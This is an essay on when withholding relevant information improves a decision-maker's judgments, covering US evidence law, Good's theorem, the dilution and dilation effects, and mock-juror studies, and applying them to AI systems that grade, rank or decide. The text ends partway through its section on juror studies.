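# When withholding information from an AI decision-maker improves or degrades its judgments

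## Why do courts keep relevant evidence from juries?

The law of evidence sets what information a court may use to decide what happened in a dispute. In the United States and other common-law countries, the factfinder (the person or body that decides the facts) is often a jury of lay people, and a judge decides what the jury may hear. Evidence that the rules bar is called inadmissible, and it includes some evidence that is true and relevant as well as evidence that is irrelevant. Excluding relevant evidence rests partly on the claim that people sometimes decide more accurately when they know less, which now also matters for AI systems that score, rank and decide.

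### Old Chief v. United States

The US Supreme Court dealt with a clear example in January 1997. Police had arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a fight that involved at least one gunshot. Federal prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a firearm in a crime of violence, and possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. For the possession charge, they had to prove he had already been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison.

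Old Chief had a conviction of the kind that bars a person from owning a gun, and he offered to concede it. The jury would then have learned only that he had such a conviction, and not what he had done. The prosecutor refused, and the trial judge backed the prosecutor. So the jury saw a court order stating that Old Chief "did knowingly and unlawfully assault Rory Dean Fenner", causing serious bodily injury, and that he had been sentenced to five years. The jury convicted him on every count.

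One of the new charges was also an assault, and Justice David Souter, writing for a majority of five, described two ways jurors might misuse the order. They might infer a bad character from the earlier attack and think him more likely to be guilty now. Or they might convict him as a precaution, "even if he should happen to be innocent momentarily". A juror who makes the first mistake gives too much weight to a real but weak clue. A juror who convicts as a precaution may have estimated the odds of guilt correctly but demands less proof, because the man seems to belong in prison anyway.

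The majority accepted that the conviction was relevant and focused on how judges should weigh such evidence. If judges weighed each item in isolation, looking only at how much it proves and how much harm it might do, lawyers would have a reason to choose the most inflammatory proof they could find over calmer proof that was equally good. The majority therefore told judges to compare an item with the other evidence available on the same point. Old Chief's concession proved the earlier conviction as conclusively as the order did, without the violent details, so the trial judge should have kept the order out.

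The holding is narrow because prosecutors may still generally choose how to prove their case. Jurors expect a story and may grow confused or resentful when lawyers replace parts of it with bare stipulations (agreed statements of fact). The majority made an exception for a defendant's legal status, which depends on an earlier judgment and is unrelated to the events on trial. The case was also easy in one respect, because the jury did not need to see the order to establish the point it was offered to prove. Exclusion is much harder to justify when the hidden item contains information that no other evidence can supply.

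In a dissent joined by three other justices in *Old Chief v. United States*, O'Connor (1997) argued that Congress had made the earlier crime an element of the offence and must have expected jurors to hear its name, because nobody is convicted of "a crime" in the abstract. She thought that jurors who weren't told the name would puzzle over the "missing chapter" and might wonder why nobody had told them what the crime was, or why owning a gun was illegal for this man at all. She also argued that the Constitution requires the government to prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, so a defendant should not be able to remove an element by conceding it. Finally, the trial judge had instructed the jury not to treat the earlier conviction as evidence of guilt, and O'Connor relied on the legal presumption that jurors follow such instructions.

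That last argument depends on whether jurors can set the assault aside when instructed to, which the presumption does not establish. The instruction protected defendants, and made the majority's ruling unnecessary, only if jurors can do this. The defence lawyers' association NACDL, an interested party, was sure that jurors cannot. It complained on the day of the ruling that prosecutors had been using the old felony as a pretext for showing jurors what a "bad person" the defendant was.

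### Relevance and the balancing test

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, set a very low bar for relevance. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the outcome. In probability notation, evidence E is relevant to a fact F if P(F | E), the probability of F given E, differs at all from P(F). Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule provides otherwise.

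Rule 403 is the general exception. It allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if its probative value (its power to prove something) is "substantially" outweighed by a danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasted time or needless repetition.

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when its dangers, such as misleading the jury, substantially outweigh its value. People often leave out the word "substantially", which changes the test. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005), a study of sitting judges, describes the rule as excluding information whose value "is outweighed" by the risk of confusing or misleading the factfinder. On that reading, a judge would exclude anything that did slightly more harm than good, whereas the actual rule lets such evidence in. Suppose, artificially, that a judge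 could score value and danger on one scale. Evidence with a value of 4 and a danger of 5 would go to the jury. If the danger were 12, the judge could exclude the evidence but wouldn't have to.

Nearly thirty years after Old Chief, past convictions were still raising the same worry under Rule 609. The rule applies when a defendant chooses to testify and the prosecution wants to use past convictions to attack the defendant's truthfulness. For convictions that did not involve dishonesty, the rule as it stood in May 2026 reversed the burden in Rule 403, keeping the conviction out unless its value outweighed its prejudicial effect. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, wrote that a large number of courts had misapplied even this test and had let in convictions that resembled the crime on trial. Furman's committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules, voted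 7–2 to recommend that the value must *substantially* outweigh the prejudice.

"Unfair prejudice" also has a technical meaning. All good evidence hurts somebody's case, and O'Connor was right that this alone is no reason to exclude it. The drafters' note printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 403* (2013) defines unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. The note advises judges to consider, before excluding evidence, whether an instruction to the jury would be likely to work and whether the party could prove the point by other means, which was the deciding question in Old Chief.

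### Accuracy-based and policy-based exclusion

Rules that exclude relevant evidence are of two kinds. Accuracy-based exclusion keeps information out because the factfinder would decide less accurately with it, while policy-based exclusion serves some other aim, whatever its effect on accuracy. Wistrich and colleagues use the legal literature's terms for these, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" respectively. Lawyer-client privilege is policy-based because it withholds information from the court so that people can speak freely to their lawyers.

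The labels fit reasons better than rules, because a single rule can have both kinds of reason behind it. Courts bar settlement offers as proof of fault partly because an offer may show only a wish for peace, which makes it weak evidence, and partly because they want to encourage settlements. The rule's drafters found the second reason more persuasive, so Wistrich and colleagues class the rule as policy-based.

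Character evidence is the main example of the accuracy-based family. Rule 404 bars using a person's character, or their earlier crimes and other misdeeds, to prove that they acted in keeping with that character on a particular occasion. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* (2015) quote a California law-reform commission's explanation that such evidence proves little, distracts the factfinder from what actually happened, and allows the factfinder to reward good people and punish bad ones whatever the rest of the evidence shows. Gershman, in *Proving the Defendant's Bad Character*, quotes an older authority on the deep human urge to punish a defendant for being "a bad man", whether or not he committed this crime.

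The ban has a large gap, because prosecutors may still introduce earlier crimes for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent or identity. *Character Assassination*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes a drug prosecution in which the only defence was mistaken identity. The accused said that he had not been in the car where police found cocaine. The judge let the prosecutor introduce his ten-year-old conviction for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute it, and the jury convicted him. It is hard to see how the old conviction could help to place him in the car except by suggesting that he is the sort of person who deals drugs, which is the inference that Rule 404 forbids.

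Concern for accuracy cannot fully explain the ban on character evidence. The rule's drafters conceded that the traditional pattern of bans and exceptions rests "more in history and experience than in logic". Under one exception, a criminal defendant may offer evidence of good character, and the prosecution may offer evidence of bad character only in response. If character evidence misled jurors, it would presumably do so in both directions. The committee that revised the rule in 2006 justified the exception as a counterweight for an accused person facing the resources of the state. Goode (2024), in *The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule*, argues for ending the ban entirely in civil cases.

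Hearsay is the other standard example, but courts exclude it for a different reason. Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the present trial and that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Suppose a neighbour testifies, "Anna told me that the van was blue", and a lawyer uses this to prove the van's colour. Anna may have seen badly, remembered wrongly or expressed herself loosely. The drafters' note to the U.S. Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) classifies these as problems of perception, memory and narration. It also explains that the common law prefers witnesses to testify under oath, in front of the factfinder, and open to cross-examination by the other side. Anna spoke under none of these conditions, so the jury has no good way to find out how reliable her statement is. The worry about character evidence is instead that jurors will read too much into information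 that may be perfectly reliable.

The drafters wrote that much hearsay may be better than testimony given in court, and that when the choice is between imperfect evidence and none, "only clear folly" would lead a court always to do without. They considered letting judges weigh each piece of hearsay on its merits but rejected the idea because it would give judges too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict. They kept a general ban with a long list of exceptions, though they recorded the complaint that this scheme is bulky and fails to separate good hearsay from bad.

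Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent Congress an amendment that narrows the ban from 1 December 2026. It concerns witnesses who contradict something they said earlier. Under the old rule, the jury could take the earlier statement as proof of what it asserted only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, for instance at a hearing or in a deposition. The amendment drops that condition. The change fits the rationale for the ban, because the witness is now testifying and the other side can ask about the earlier statement.

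### Bentham, free proof and Schauer's reply

In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham argued against excluding relevant evidence. He thought courts should find facts as people do in the rest of life, by considering whatever bears on the question. Factfinders can discount weak or suspect evidence when they hear it, but they can't weigh evidence they never receive, so a rule of exclusion keeps out truth along with error. Bentham would exclude evidence mainly when the delay, expense or trouble of hearing it outweighed its value.

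Much of continental Europe comes close to what scholars call free proof. Professional judges there play the central part in weighing evidence, and they may consider nearly everything that is relevant and lawfully obtained. Common-law systems restrict evidence more. Dufraimont writes in *Evidence Law and the Jury* that this is counterintuitive for a system that seeks truth, because truth seems most likely to emerge when people reason freely from all the available information. The orthodox explanation is that jurors lack training in weighing evidence, so the rules let a professional judge control what reaches them.

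If that were the full explanation, a judge sitting without a jury would hardly need the rules, and many American judges act as if this were so. Wistrich and colleagues collect court opinions and commentary showing that judges apply the rules more loosely when they try cases alone, on the theory that a professional can safely handle material that a jury could not.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer disputed that theory in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law* (2006). He argued that judges have many of the same weaknesses of reasoning as jurors and overestimate their ability to overcome them. Free proof relies on the decision-maker to notice when a piece of evidence is having too much influence, and an overconfident judge will not notice. A rule that someone else wrote in advance does not depend on the judge's self-knowledge. Schauer also argued that exclusion rules change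 what the parties do. A lawyer who cannot use the neighbour's account has to find Anna, so the hearsay rule can improve the evidence that reaches court as well as reduce the amount of it.

Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Which Evidence Law?*, accepted much of this and then asked which rules should bind judges. His most awkward example is expert testimony. To decide whether an expert is good enough to be heard, a judge must learn about the expert's methods and at least the main content of the testimony, so a judge who excludes the testimony has already heard it. A jury trial avoids this problem because the judge acts as gatekeeper, seeing everything and deciding what the jury may see. The federal rules also require judges to keep inadmissible material from even being hinted at in front of the jury. A judge sitting alone has no gatekeeper, and although the courts could appoint a second judge to rule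 on admissibility, Sinnott-Armstrong thought this too cumbersome for an overburdened system.

Sinnott-Armstrong's other objections show how much depends on who is deciding. Judges do not need a hearsay rule to make lawyers find better witnesses, because they can demand them. Experience may also change which evidence misleads. Victims of abuse often look down or away when they testify, and jurors who have never seen this may take it for lying, while a judge who has seen it many times may not. Second-hand testimony could then serve a jury better than the victim's own, and the usual case for the hearsay rule would be stronger for judges than for jurors. Sinnott-Armstrong admitted that this was speculation. Schauer had noted that there was little research on judges' reasoning and even less comparing judges with jurors. *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence*, another reply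 to Schauer's article, welcomed his call for more data.

Schauer's argument is more useful outside the courtroom because it applies to any decision-maker that gives some kinds of information the wrong weight and cannot reliably correct for it. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given decision-maker has this problem, and the answer may differ from one kind of information to the next.

### Where an AI system gets its information

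AI systems already do work of this sort. Developers use language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text, to grade other models' answers. Employers use AI to sort job applicants, and the American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The federal committee on evidence rules has focused on AI as a source of evidence. Its proposed Rule 707 would require AI output offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts. Furman reported that the committee revised the draft in May 2026 and postponed it for further study. The draft does not address AI systems that act as the factfinder.

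A language model gets information from its training data, which it learned from before anyone used it, and from its context, which is the text it receives along with a question, such as a case file, a job application or an essay to be marked. Someone who wants to keep a fact from the model may have to remove it from both, because deleting it from one doesn't delete it from the other.

In Old Chief's case, deleting the earlier assault from the file might not hide it from a language model asked to decide the gun charge. O'Connor's dissent, which is public, quotes the key passage of the order, including the victim's name. A model trained on the dissent might recognise Old Chief's name and recall the assault. Courts face a similar problem with jurors who have read about a case in the newspapers.

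Courts have no real equivalent to removing material from a model's training data, because judges don't control what jurors learned before they were summoned. Leaving a subject out of the training data affects every decision the model later makes, including those the knowledge would have helped, and restoring it requires either more training or supplying the material in each context. Deleting a line from the context affects only one decision, and the next user can put it back.

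Telling a model to disregard information in its context is easier than blinding it, which means making sure it never receives the information. O'Connor relied on an instruction to disregard. Blinding requires a gatekeeper, which a judge sitting alone doesn't have. Sinnott-Armstrong thought a second judge would be too cumbersome for the courts, but an AI system could use a second model to read the whole file, remove what the deciding model should not see and pass on the rest.

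## Can a rational decision-maker do better with less information?

The British statistician I. J. Good gave a mathematical counterpart to Bentham's argument for letting courts hear everything relevant in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Good proved that a rational decision-maker should expect to do at least as well by looking at free information before deciding as by ignoring it. Anyone who wants to hide true and relevant evidence to improve accuracy therefore has to show that one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

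### Good's theorem

Good's decision-maker maximises expected utility. It assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is, averages those numbers for each act, weighted by probability, and picks the act with the highest average. It also updates by Bayes' rule, so after learning e, its new probability for a hypothesis h is P(h | e), the probability it had already assigned to h supposing e is true.

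Suppose a free observation has several possible results, exactly one of which will occur. Write P(e) for the probability of result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that result. Someone who decides without looking must choose one act to cover every result, and can expect at best

max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ].

Someone who looks first can choose a different act for each result, and expects

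Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ].

A rational decision-maker's expected utility is at least as high when it observes a result before choosing as when it chooses without looking. The act that is best without looking is still available after every result, so the best act given that result does at least as well. Because this holds for each result, it also holds on average. The two expected utilities are equal only when a single act is best whatever the result, which means that the observation could never have changed the decision.

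In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing a tax regime to maximize total income. If it can give each state the regime that works best there, total income cannot be lower than under a single national regime.

The theorem is about what a decision-maker can expect before seeing the evidence. True evidence can still mislead in a particular case, for example when an innocent man owns the same shoes as the burglar.

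Good's title refers to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's rule that anyone working out a probability should use all the evidence they have. In 1957 A. J. Ayer had asked what justifies this rule. He imagined a bet on a horse called Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct, and it isn't obvious why a gambler should prefer the second. Good answered that the gambler can expect to do better with the second. To extend the argument to evidence a person already has, Good treated that evidence as a record and consulting it as one more free observation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the argument back to Leonard Savage in 1954, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and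 an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

Savage gives the shortest version of the argument that more information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes its key step, that "the person is free to ignore the observation". Similarly, a juror who can set evidence aside loses nothing by hearing it, and O'Connor's dissent in Old Chief relied on this freedom when it presumed that jurors follow an instruction to disregard evidence.

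The American statistician David Blackwell had proved a more general result in the early 1950s. He compared "experiments", sources of evidence whose results are more likely in some states of the world than in others. Experiment A ranks above experiment B if someone with A's result could produce B's by deleting detail or adding noise. A full case file ranks above a redacted one because anyone with the full file could redact it. Blackwell showed that A ranks above B exactly when every expected-utility maximiser does at least as well with A, whatever the decision. Good's theorem covers the case in which B reveals nothing. Many pairs cannot be ranked. A fingerprint report, for example, may be more useful than an eyewitness for one decision and less useful for another.

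The proof of Good's theorem assumes that the information is free and that choosing an act does not change how likely the states of the world are. It also assumes that the decision-maker has a single precise set of probabilities, will correctly weigh whatever it learns, and is certain that it will. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds a technical condition on how probabilities sum over infinitely many cases. Ahmed and Salow note that the theorem also fails for people who dislike risk in ways that expected-utility theory rules out. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions.

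Good's argument also does not work when one person decides whether *someone else* should learn something, as Neth mentions in *Rational Aversion to Information*. This limit matters especially for courts, where a trial judge rules on what a jury may hear. A developer who decides what to put in a model's context is in the same position. The judge may have good reason to expect the jury to decide worse with the evidence, even if the jury may expect to decide better.

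### A worked example

Suppose the other evidence in a case puts the probability of guilt at 0.5. A wrong conviction counts as a loss of 3, a wrong acquittal as a loss of 1, and a correct verdict as no loss. Sixty percent of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones have a criminal record.

If the probability of guilt is p, convicting has an expected loss of 3 × (1 − p) and acquitting has an expected loss of p. Convicting is better only when p is above 0.75.

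A factfinder who never learns about the record acquits everyone. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the expected loss is 0.5.

Suppose instead that the factfinder sees the record and weighs it correctly. Records are 1.5 times as common among the guilty as among the innocent, so a record changes the odds of guilt from even to three to two, a probability of 0.6. The absence of a record lowers the probability to 0.4. Neither figure justifies a conviction, so the loss is still 0.5. The record easily meets Rule 401's test of relevance, but in this case it cannot change a correct verdict.

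A factfinder who treats a record as if it were nine times as common among the guilty as among the innocent will put the probability of guilt at 0.9 for everyone who has one, and convict them all. Out of 100 defendants, 20 are innocent people with records, and convicting them produces a loss of 60. Another 20 are guilty people without records, and acquitting them produces a loss of 20. The total loss is 80, or 0.8 per defendant.

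If instead 90% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent have a record, convicting everyone with a record punishes 5 innocent people, for a loss of 15, and frees 5 guilty ones, for a loss of 5. The average loss per defendant falls to 0.2. Overweighting the record does no harm here, because a factfinder who treats it as ninety-nine-to-one evidence convicts the same people.

| Expected loss per defendant | Record in 60% of guilty, 40% of innocent | Record in 90% of guilty, 10% of innocent |
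|---|---|---|
| Factfinder never sees the record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Factfinder weighs it correctly | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Factfinder overweights it | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If errors are weighted this way and the starting odds are even, convicting because of the record is better than ignoring it only if the record is more than three times as common among the guilty as among the innocent. So hiding the record helps only when the true ratio is below three and the factfinder treats it as above three, which changes the verdict from acquittal to conviction.

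How weak a record must be for exaggerating it to do harm depends on the other evidence in the case. Suppose that evidence puts the probability of guilt at 0.7, and the record is again the weaker one. Without the record, the factfinder still acquits everyone, at a loss of 0.7. With it, the correct probability of guilt for someone with a record is 0.78, which justifies conviction, and the loss falls to 0.64. A factfinder who mistakes the record for nine-to-one evidence reaches the same verdicts and so also loses 0.64. The record therefore helps here, although it did harm in the earlier case when exaggerated to the same degree. That is a point in favour of weighing evidence case by case, as Rule 403 does, over a general ban like Rule 404, at least if the judge can tell the two cases apart.

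### Misweighing

The harm in the example comes from overreaction, in which evidence moves a belief further than Bayes' rule allows. Underreaction, in which the belief moves in the right direction but not far enough, is much less dangerous. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, explains that someone who underreacts can never do worse with some information than with none, while for someone who overreacts there is always a decision in which the loss has no upper limit. This is because an overreactor can abandon a good default for an act that the evidence does not support, whereas an underreactor only keeps the default when switching would have been better. A factfinder who treated the 90-and-10 record as two-to-one evidence would stop at a probability of 0.67, acquit everyone and lose 0.5, the same loss as if the record had stayed hidden.

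Even so, an underreactor may do worse with *more* information than with some. In Whitmeyer's example, an act pays 20 if a hypothesis is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only when the hypothesis's probability exceeds 0.6. The decision-maker starts at 0.5 and always updates half as far as it should. A simple test result that ought to raise the probability to 0.75 raises it to 0.625, still enough to act on. A more detailed test splits that result into a weaker one that ought to give 0.625 and a stronger one that ought to give 0.875. After the weaker result, the decision-maker reaches only 0.5625 and wrongly fails to act. Its expected payoff drops from 5 with the simple test to about 4.6 with the detailed one, though a Bayesian would get 5 from either.

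Whitmeyer then considers every updating rule that distorts the correct probability in a fixed way. Bayes' rule is the only one of these under which more information never hurts and always improves some decision.

Expecting to make a mistake can be reason enough to refuse information. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) interprets Good's theorem in terms of AI alignment as "A Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself". Neth objects that a rational agent may have grounds to withhold some of that trust.

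Neth's character Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias, and can choose whether to see the first toss before betting. If the first toss comes up heads, the correct probability of another head is two-thirds. Ann would then place a small bet, winning or losing $1, with an expected gain of a third of a dollar. But she might overreact, become 90% confident of another head, and place a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10. At the correct probability, that bet has an expected loss of $2. If Ann thinks the chance of overreacting is above one in seven, she should refuse to see the first toss. This is true even if she in fact always weighs evidence perfectly, because her choice depends on how likely she thinks an error is. Neth notes that AI agents can malfunction too.

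Neth uses the same reasoning to defend blind grading. A teacher who knows that George got an A on his last paper has real evidence about the quality of the new one, but may suspect before grading it that they will give that evidence too much weight.

### The dilution effect

People can also give good evidence too little weight when it comes with irrelevant information, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley reported that people drew weaker predictions from a useful fact about a person when they were also given useless details about that person.

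James Shanteau had shown something similar in 1975 with beads. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one box, replacing each after it was drawn, and participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box. After two white beads, their average estimate was 69.3%. The next two beads were one white and one red, which cancel out, but the estimate fell to 64.0%. After another such pair, it fell to 60.6%. The correct answer was about 84% at all three points.

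Dilution of this kind is underreaction to the useful evidence, so the decision is still no worse than it would be with no evidence. But it can be worse than it would be with the useful evidence alone. Suppose irrelevant details lead a factfinder to treat the 90-and-10 record as two-to-one evidence instead of nine-to-one. The expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and removing the details would bring it back to 0.2.

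That remedy assumes people judge the useful evidence well when they see it alone. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the effect in five experiments but traced it to a different error. People combined the useful and useless evidence accurately but went wrong when the useless piece was missing. An earlier paper on the same question, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, describes people as overestimating the useful piece when it stood alone. If so, removing the useless piece would make judgments less accurate. The earlier work used simple perceptual stimuli, and Shanteau's participants made the opposite error, underestimating the two white beads from the start. Applying either finding to a case file without testing it there would be rash.

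In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart concluded from two experiments that irrelevant details change how typical of a group a person seems. Details that make the person seem less typical weaken predictions based on group membership, while details that make the person seem more typical can strengthen them. Deleting irrelevant details from a file may therefore push judgments in either direction.

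Sometimes evidence moves belief the wrong way. Medical Xpress (2011) reported on research into this "weak evidence effect". Participants estimated how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who had just read that a bill offered a $250 tax credit for buying one gave lower estimates than those who hadn't, although even a small tax credit should make such purchases slightly more likely. Whitmeyer's reassurance about underreaction does not cover this mistake, because underreaction means moving too little in the right direction.

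### A wrong model of how the evidence arose

Part of the dilution effect may come from applying a reasonable assumption where it doesn't hold. In conversation, people usually mention things because they matter. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that participants expect the same in experiments, so they misunderstand why they were given useless details and treat them as relevant.

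A decision-maker can make this error even if its arithmetic is correct. In the earlier example, 90% of guilty and 10% of innocent defendants have a record. But if the police found their suspects by searching the files of people with convictions, every suspect has a record, so it no longer helps separate the guilty from the innocent. A factfinder who knows the usual rates but not how the police searched will convict everyone, at an expected loss of 1.5. Without hearing of the record, the factfinder would have had an expected loss of 0.5. A trained model can fail in a similar way by relying on an input that is misleading in the cases it now faces.

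Someone may also choose which true facts to share to manipulate the decision-maker. A Bayesian who understands how the facts were chosen can correct for this. Neth argues that a person who doubts they can do so may sensibly stop listening.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which the observer cannot tell exactly what the evidence is. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and a quick glance narrows its position to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the observer now thinks the number is probably even, when it is actually odd. The same kind of error happens at every position. If a bet on either odd or even costs 60 cents and returns a dollar if it wins, someone who hasn't looked will decline both bets, but someone who has looked will buy the losing one.

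An observer who knew that the glance had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities could work out that the hand must be at 53. Ahmed and Salow's case depends on the observer not knowing this, and they accept that philosophers dispute whether evidence can work that way. Good's proof avoids the problem by assuming that the possible observations never overlap.

### Dilation

Good's theorem also assumes precise probabilities, which people often lack. In Wheeler's example, a ticket pays 100 euros if Germany wins the next football World Cup. Wheeler would pay up to 10 euros for it but would not sell it for less than 90. Those prices correspond to probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

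When probabilities are given as ranges rather than single numbers, free information can leave a decision-maker less certain whatever the information turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, illustrate it with two coin tosses. Each toss has exactly a 0.5 probability of landing heads, but nobody knows how the tosses are connected. The second may always match the first, always differ from it, or do anything in between. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 0.5. After the first toss, it could be anything from 0 to 1, whether that toss landed heads or tails.

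Suppose a cautious bettor judges each bet by its worst case. Before the first toss, the bettor would buy a ticket that costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the second toss is heads, because the expected gain is 10 cents. After seeing the first toss, the bettor would refuse the ticket, because the worst case is now a certain loss of 40 cents. This happens whether the first toss is heads or tails, so the bettor would rather not see it.

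When a witness keeps looking at the floor, a juror may be sure that this is evidence about the witness's honesty without knowing whether liars or frightened truth-tellers do it more. Watching the witness then widens the range of reasonable opinions about whether the witness is honest.

Whether this is a reason to withhold evidence depends on where the range comes from. Wasserman and Seidenfeld distinguish a decision-maker who has not yet worked out exact probabilities from one whose opinion really is a range. Only the first can reduce dilation by doing more work, such as finding out how honest witnesses behave. In a reply to their paper, Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation only reveals existing uncertainty about the connection between two events. On that view, a juror who never sees the witness feels surer than one who does, but is equally ignorant.

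Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects questions people care about, but they cited real examples. One came from expert systems, an early form of AI that reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. The researchers who found it suggested not gathering the information that caused the dilation.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows another remedy for a decision-maker that goes by the worst case. Free information can make such a decision-maker worse off if it *must* act on what it learns. If it may also commit beforehand to doing the same thing whatever the result, as the bettor can by buying the ticket before looking, the information cannot lower its guaranteed value.

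### Costs of attention and reactions from others

Good limited the theorem to information with negligible costs. As Neth remarks, nobody thinks that a shopper has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. In the first version of the worked example, correctly weighing the record gains nothing, so any time spent on it is wasted. In the second version, the record saves 0.3 per defendant and is worth examining at any cost below that. Rule 403 and Bentham make a similar allowance for cost.

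Information can also hurt when other people know the decision-maker has it and change their behaviour. In a game Wheeler describes, for example, a player earns 2 while ignorant and at most 1.5 once informed.

### Correcting the weight instead of hiding the evidence

Bentham would have replied that a factfinder who misweighs evidence needs help weighing it. The theorem supports this. If someone can make the factfinder treat the record as 1.5-to-one evidence, showing the record is never worse than hiding it, and is better in the case that starts at 0.7. But the requirements for making that correction are difficult to meet.

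One approach is to decide in advance how much weight to give the information. Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice to look first with a principle they call Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational agent makes its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent may choose the same act for every answer, and it need not learn the answer itself. For example, it could avoid the problem of the unmarked clock by programming a computer to place a bet according to a fact that only the computer can detect.

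A developer could apply this to an AI judge by having it estimate guilt from the file with any criminal record removed, then using a formula to multiply the odds by 1.5 if the defendant has a record. The developer would need the true rates for defendants who reached court by the same route, as the police search example showed. The formula would also count some evidence twice if the record and the other evidence were connected, for instance if an eyewitness had picked the defendant out of an album of convicted people. This correction still requires blinding, because the AI judge must not see the record while it estimates guilt from the other evidence.

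Another approach is to adjust the judgment afterwards. If a factfinder always treats 1.5-to-one evidence as nine-to-one, dividing its odds by six corrects the error. That works only if the exaggeration is stable from case to case and the factfinder reports a probability, which juries don't do because they report verdicts. AI judges can give probabilities, but correcting them requires measuring how far each kind of evidence shifts them.

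The easiest approach is to ask the decision-maker to correct itself, as judges do when they instruct jurors to disregard something. Schauer's worry about overconfidence applies to any decision-maker asked to do this.

The worked example shows roughly how reliable a correction must be. Suppose that half of all cases start at a probability of guilt of 0.5 and half at 0.7, and that 60% of guilty and 40% of innocent defendants have a record. Hiding the record from the factfinder gives an average loss of 0.60. Showing it to a factfinder who weighs it correctly gives 0.57, and showing it to one who treats it as nine-to-one evidence gives 0.72. With these numbers, a correction that either works completely or fails completely must work more than four times in five to do better than hiding the record.

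## Can jurors and judges ignore what they have heard?

American courts presume, as O'Connor did in her Old Chief dissent, that jurors follow an instruction to disregard evidence. Many of the judges who apply the presumption don't believe it. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote that all practicing lawyers know it "to be unmitigated fiction". Psychologists have tested the presumption many times, mostly with mock jurors, who read, hear or watch an invented trial and then say how they would vote.

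Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 of these studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. The law professor Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, quotes their description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

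For evidence that helped the prosecution, the remaining effect was larger when the judge gave no reason for the ruling or said the evidence had been obtained illegally. It was smaller when the judge called the evidence unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant to the case. The effect was also smaller when there was a general reminder at the end of the trial, and four tests suggested that deliberation reduces it. These are mostly comparisons between studies that differed in other ways too, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies one thing at a time.

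### The reason for the ruling

One of the earliest experiments gave the most discouraging result. In 1959 Dale Broeder described how researchers at the University of Chicago had played a recorded trial to 30 mock juries. A passenger was suing a driver over a collision, and the driver was so clearly at fault that 28 of the juries found for the passenger. According to Wistrich and colleagues, juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when they learned the driver was insured. When a lawyer objected to the mention of insurance and the judge told the jury to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000. Broeder attributed the increase to the "fuss", which had drawn attention to the insurance.

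Thirty juries split three ways is a small sample. The experiment also had no group that heard nothing about insurance, so it can't show what effect withholding that information would have had (and real jurors often speculate about insurance even when nobody mentions it). Some later studies found the same backfire effect and others did not.

Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers published a more informative experiment in 1997. Students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbour. The evidence was weak apart from a wiretapped phone call in which he incriminated himself.

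| What the students read about the phone call | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge admitted it | 79% |
| The judge excluded it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
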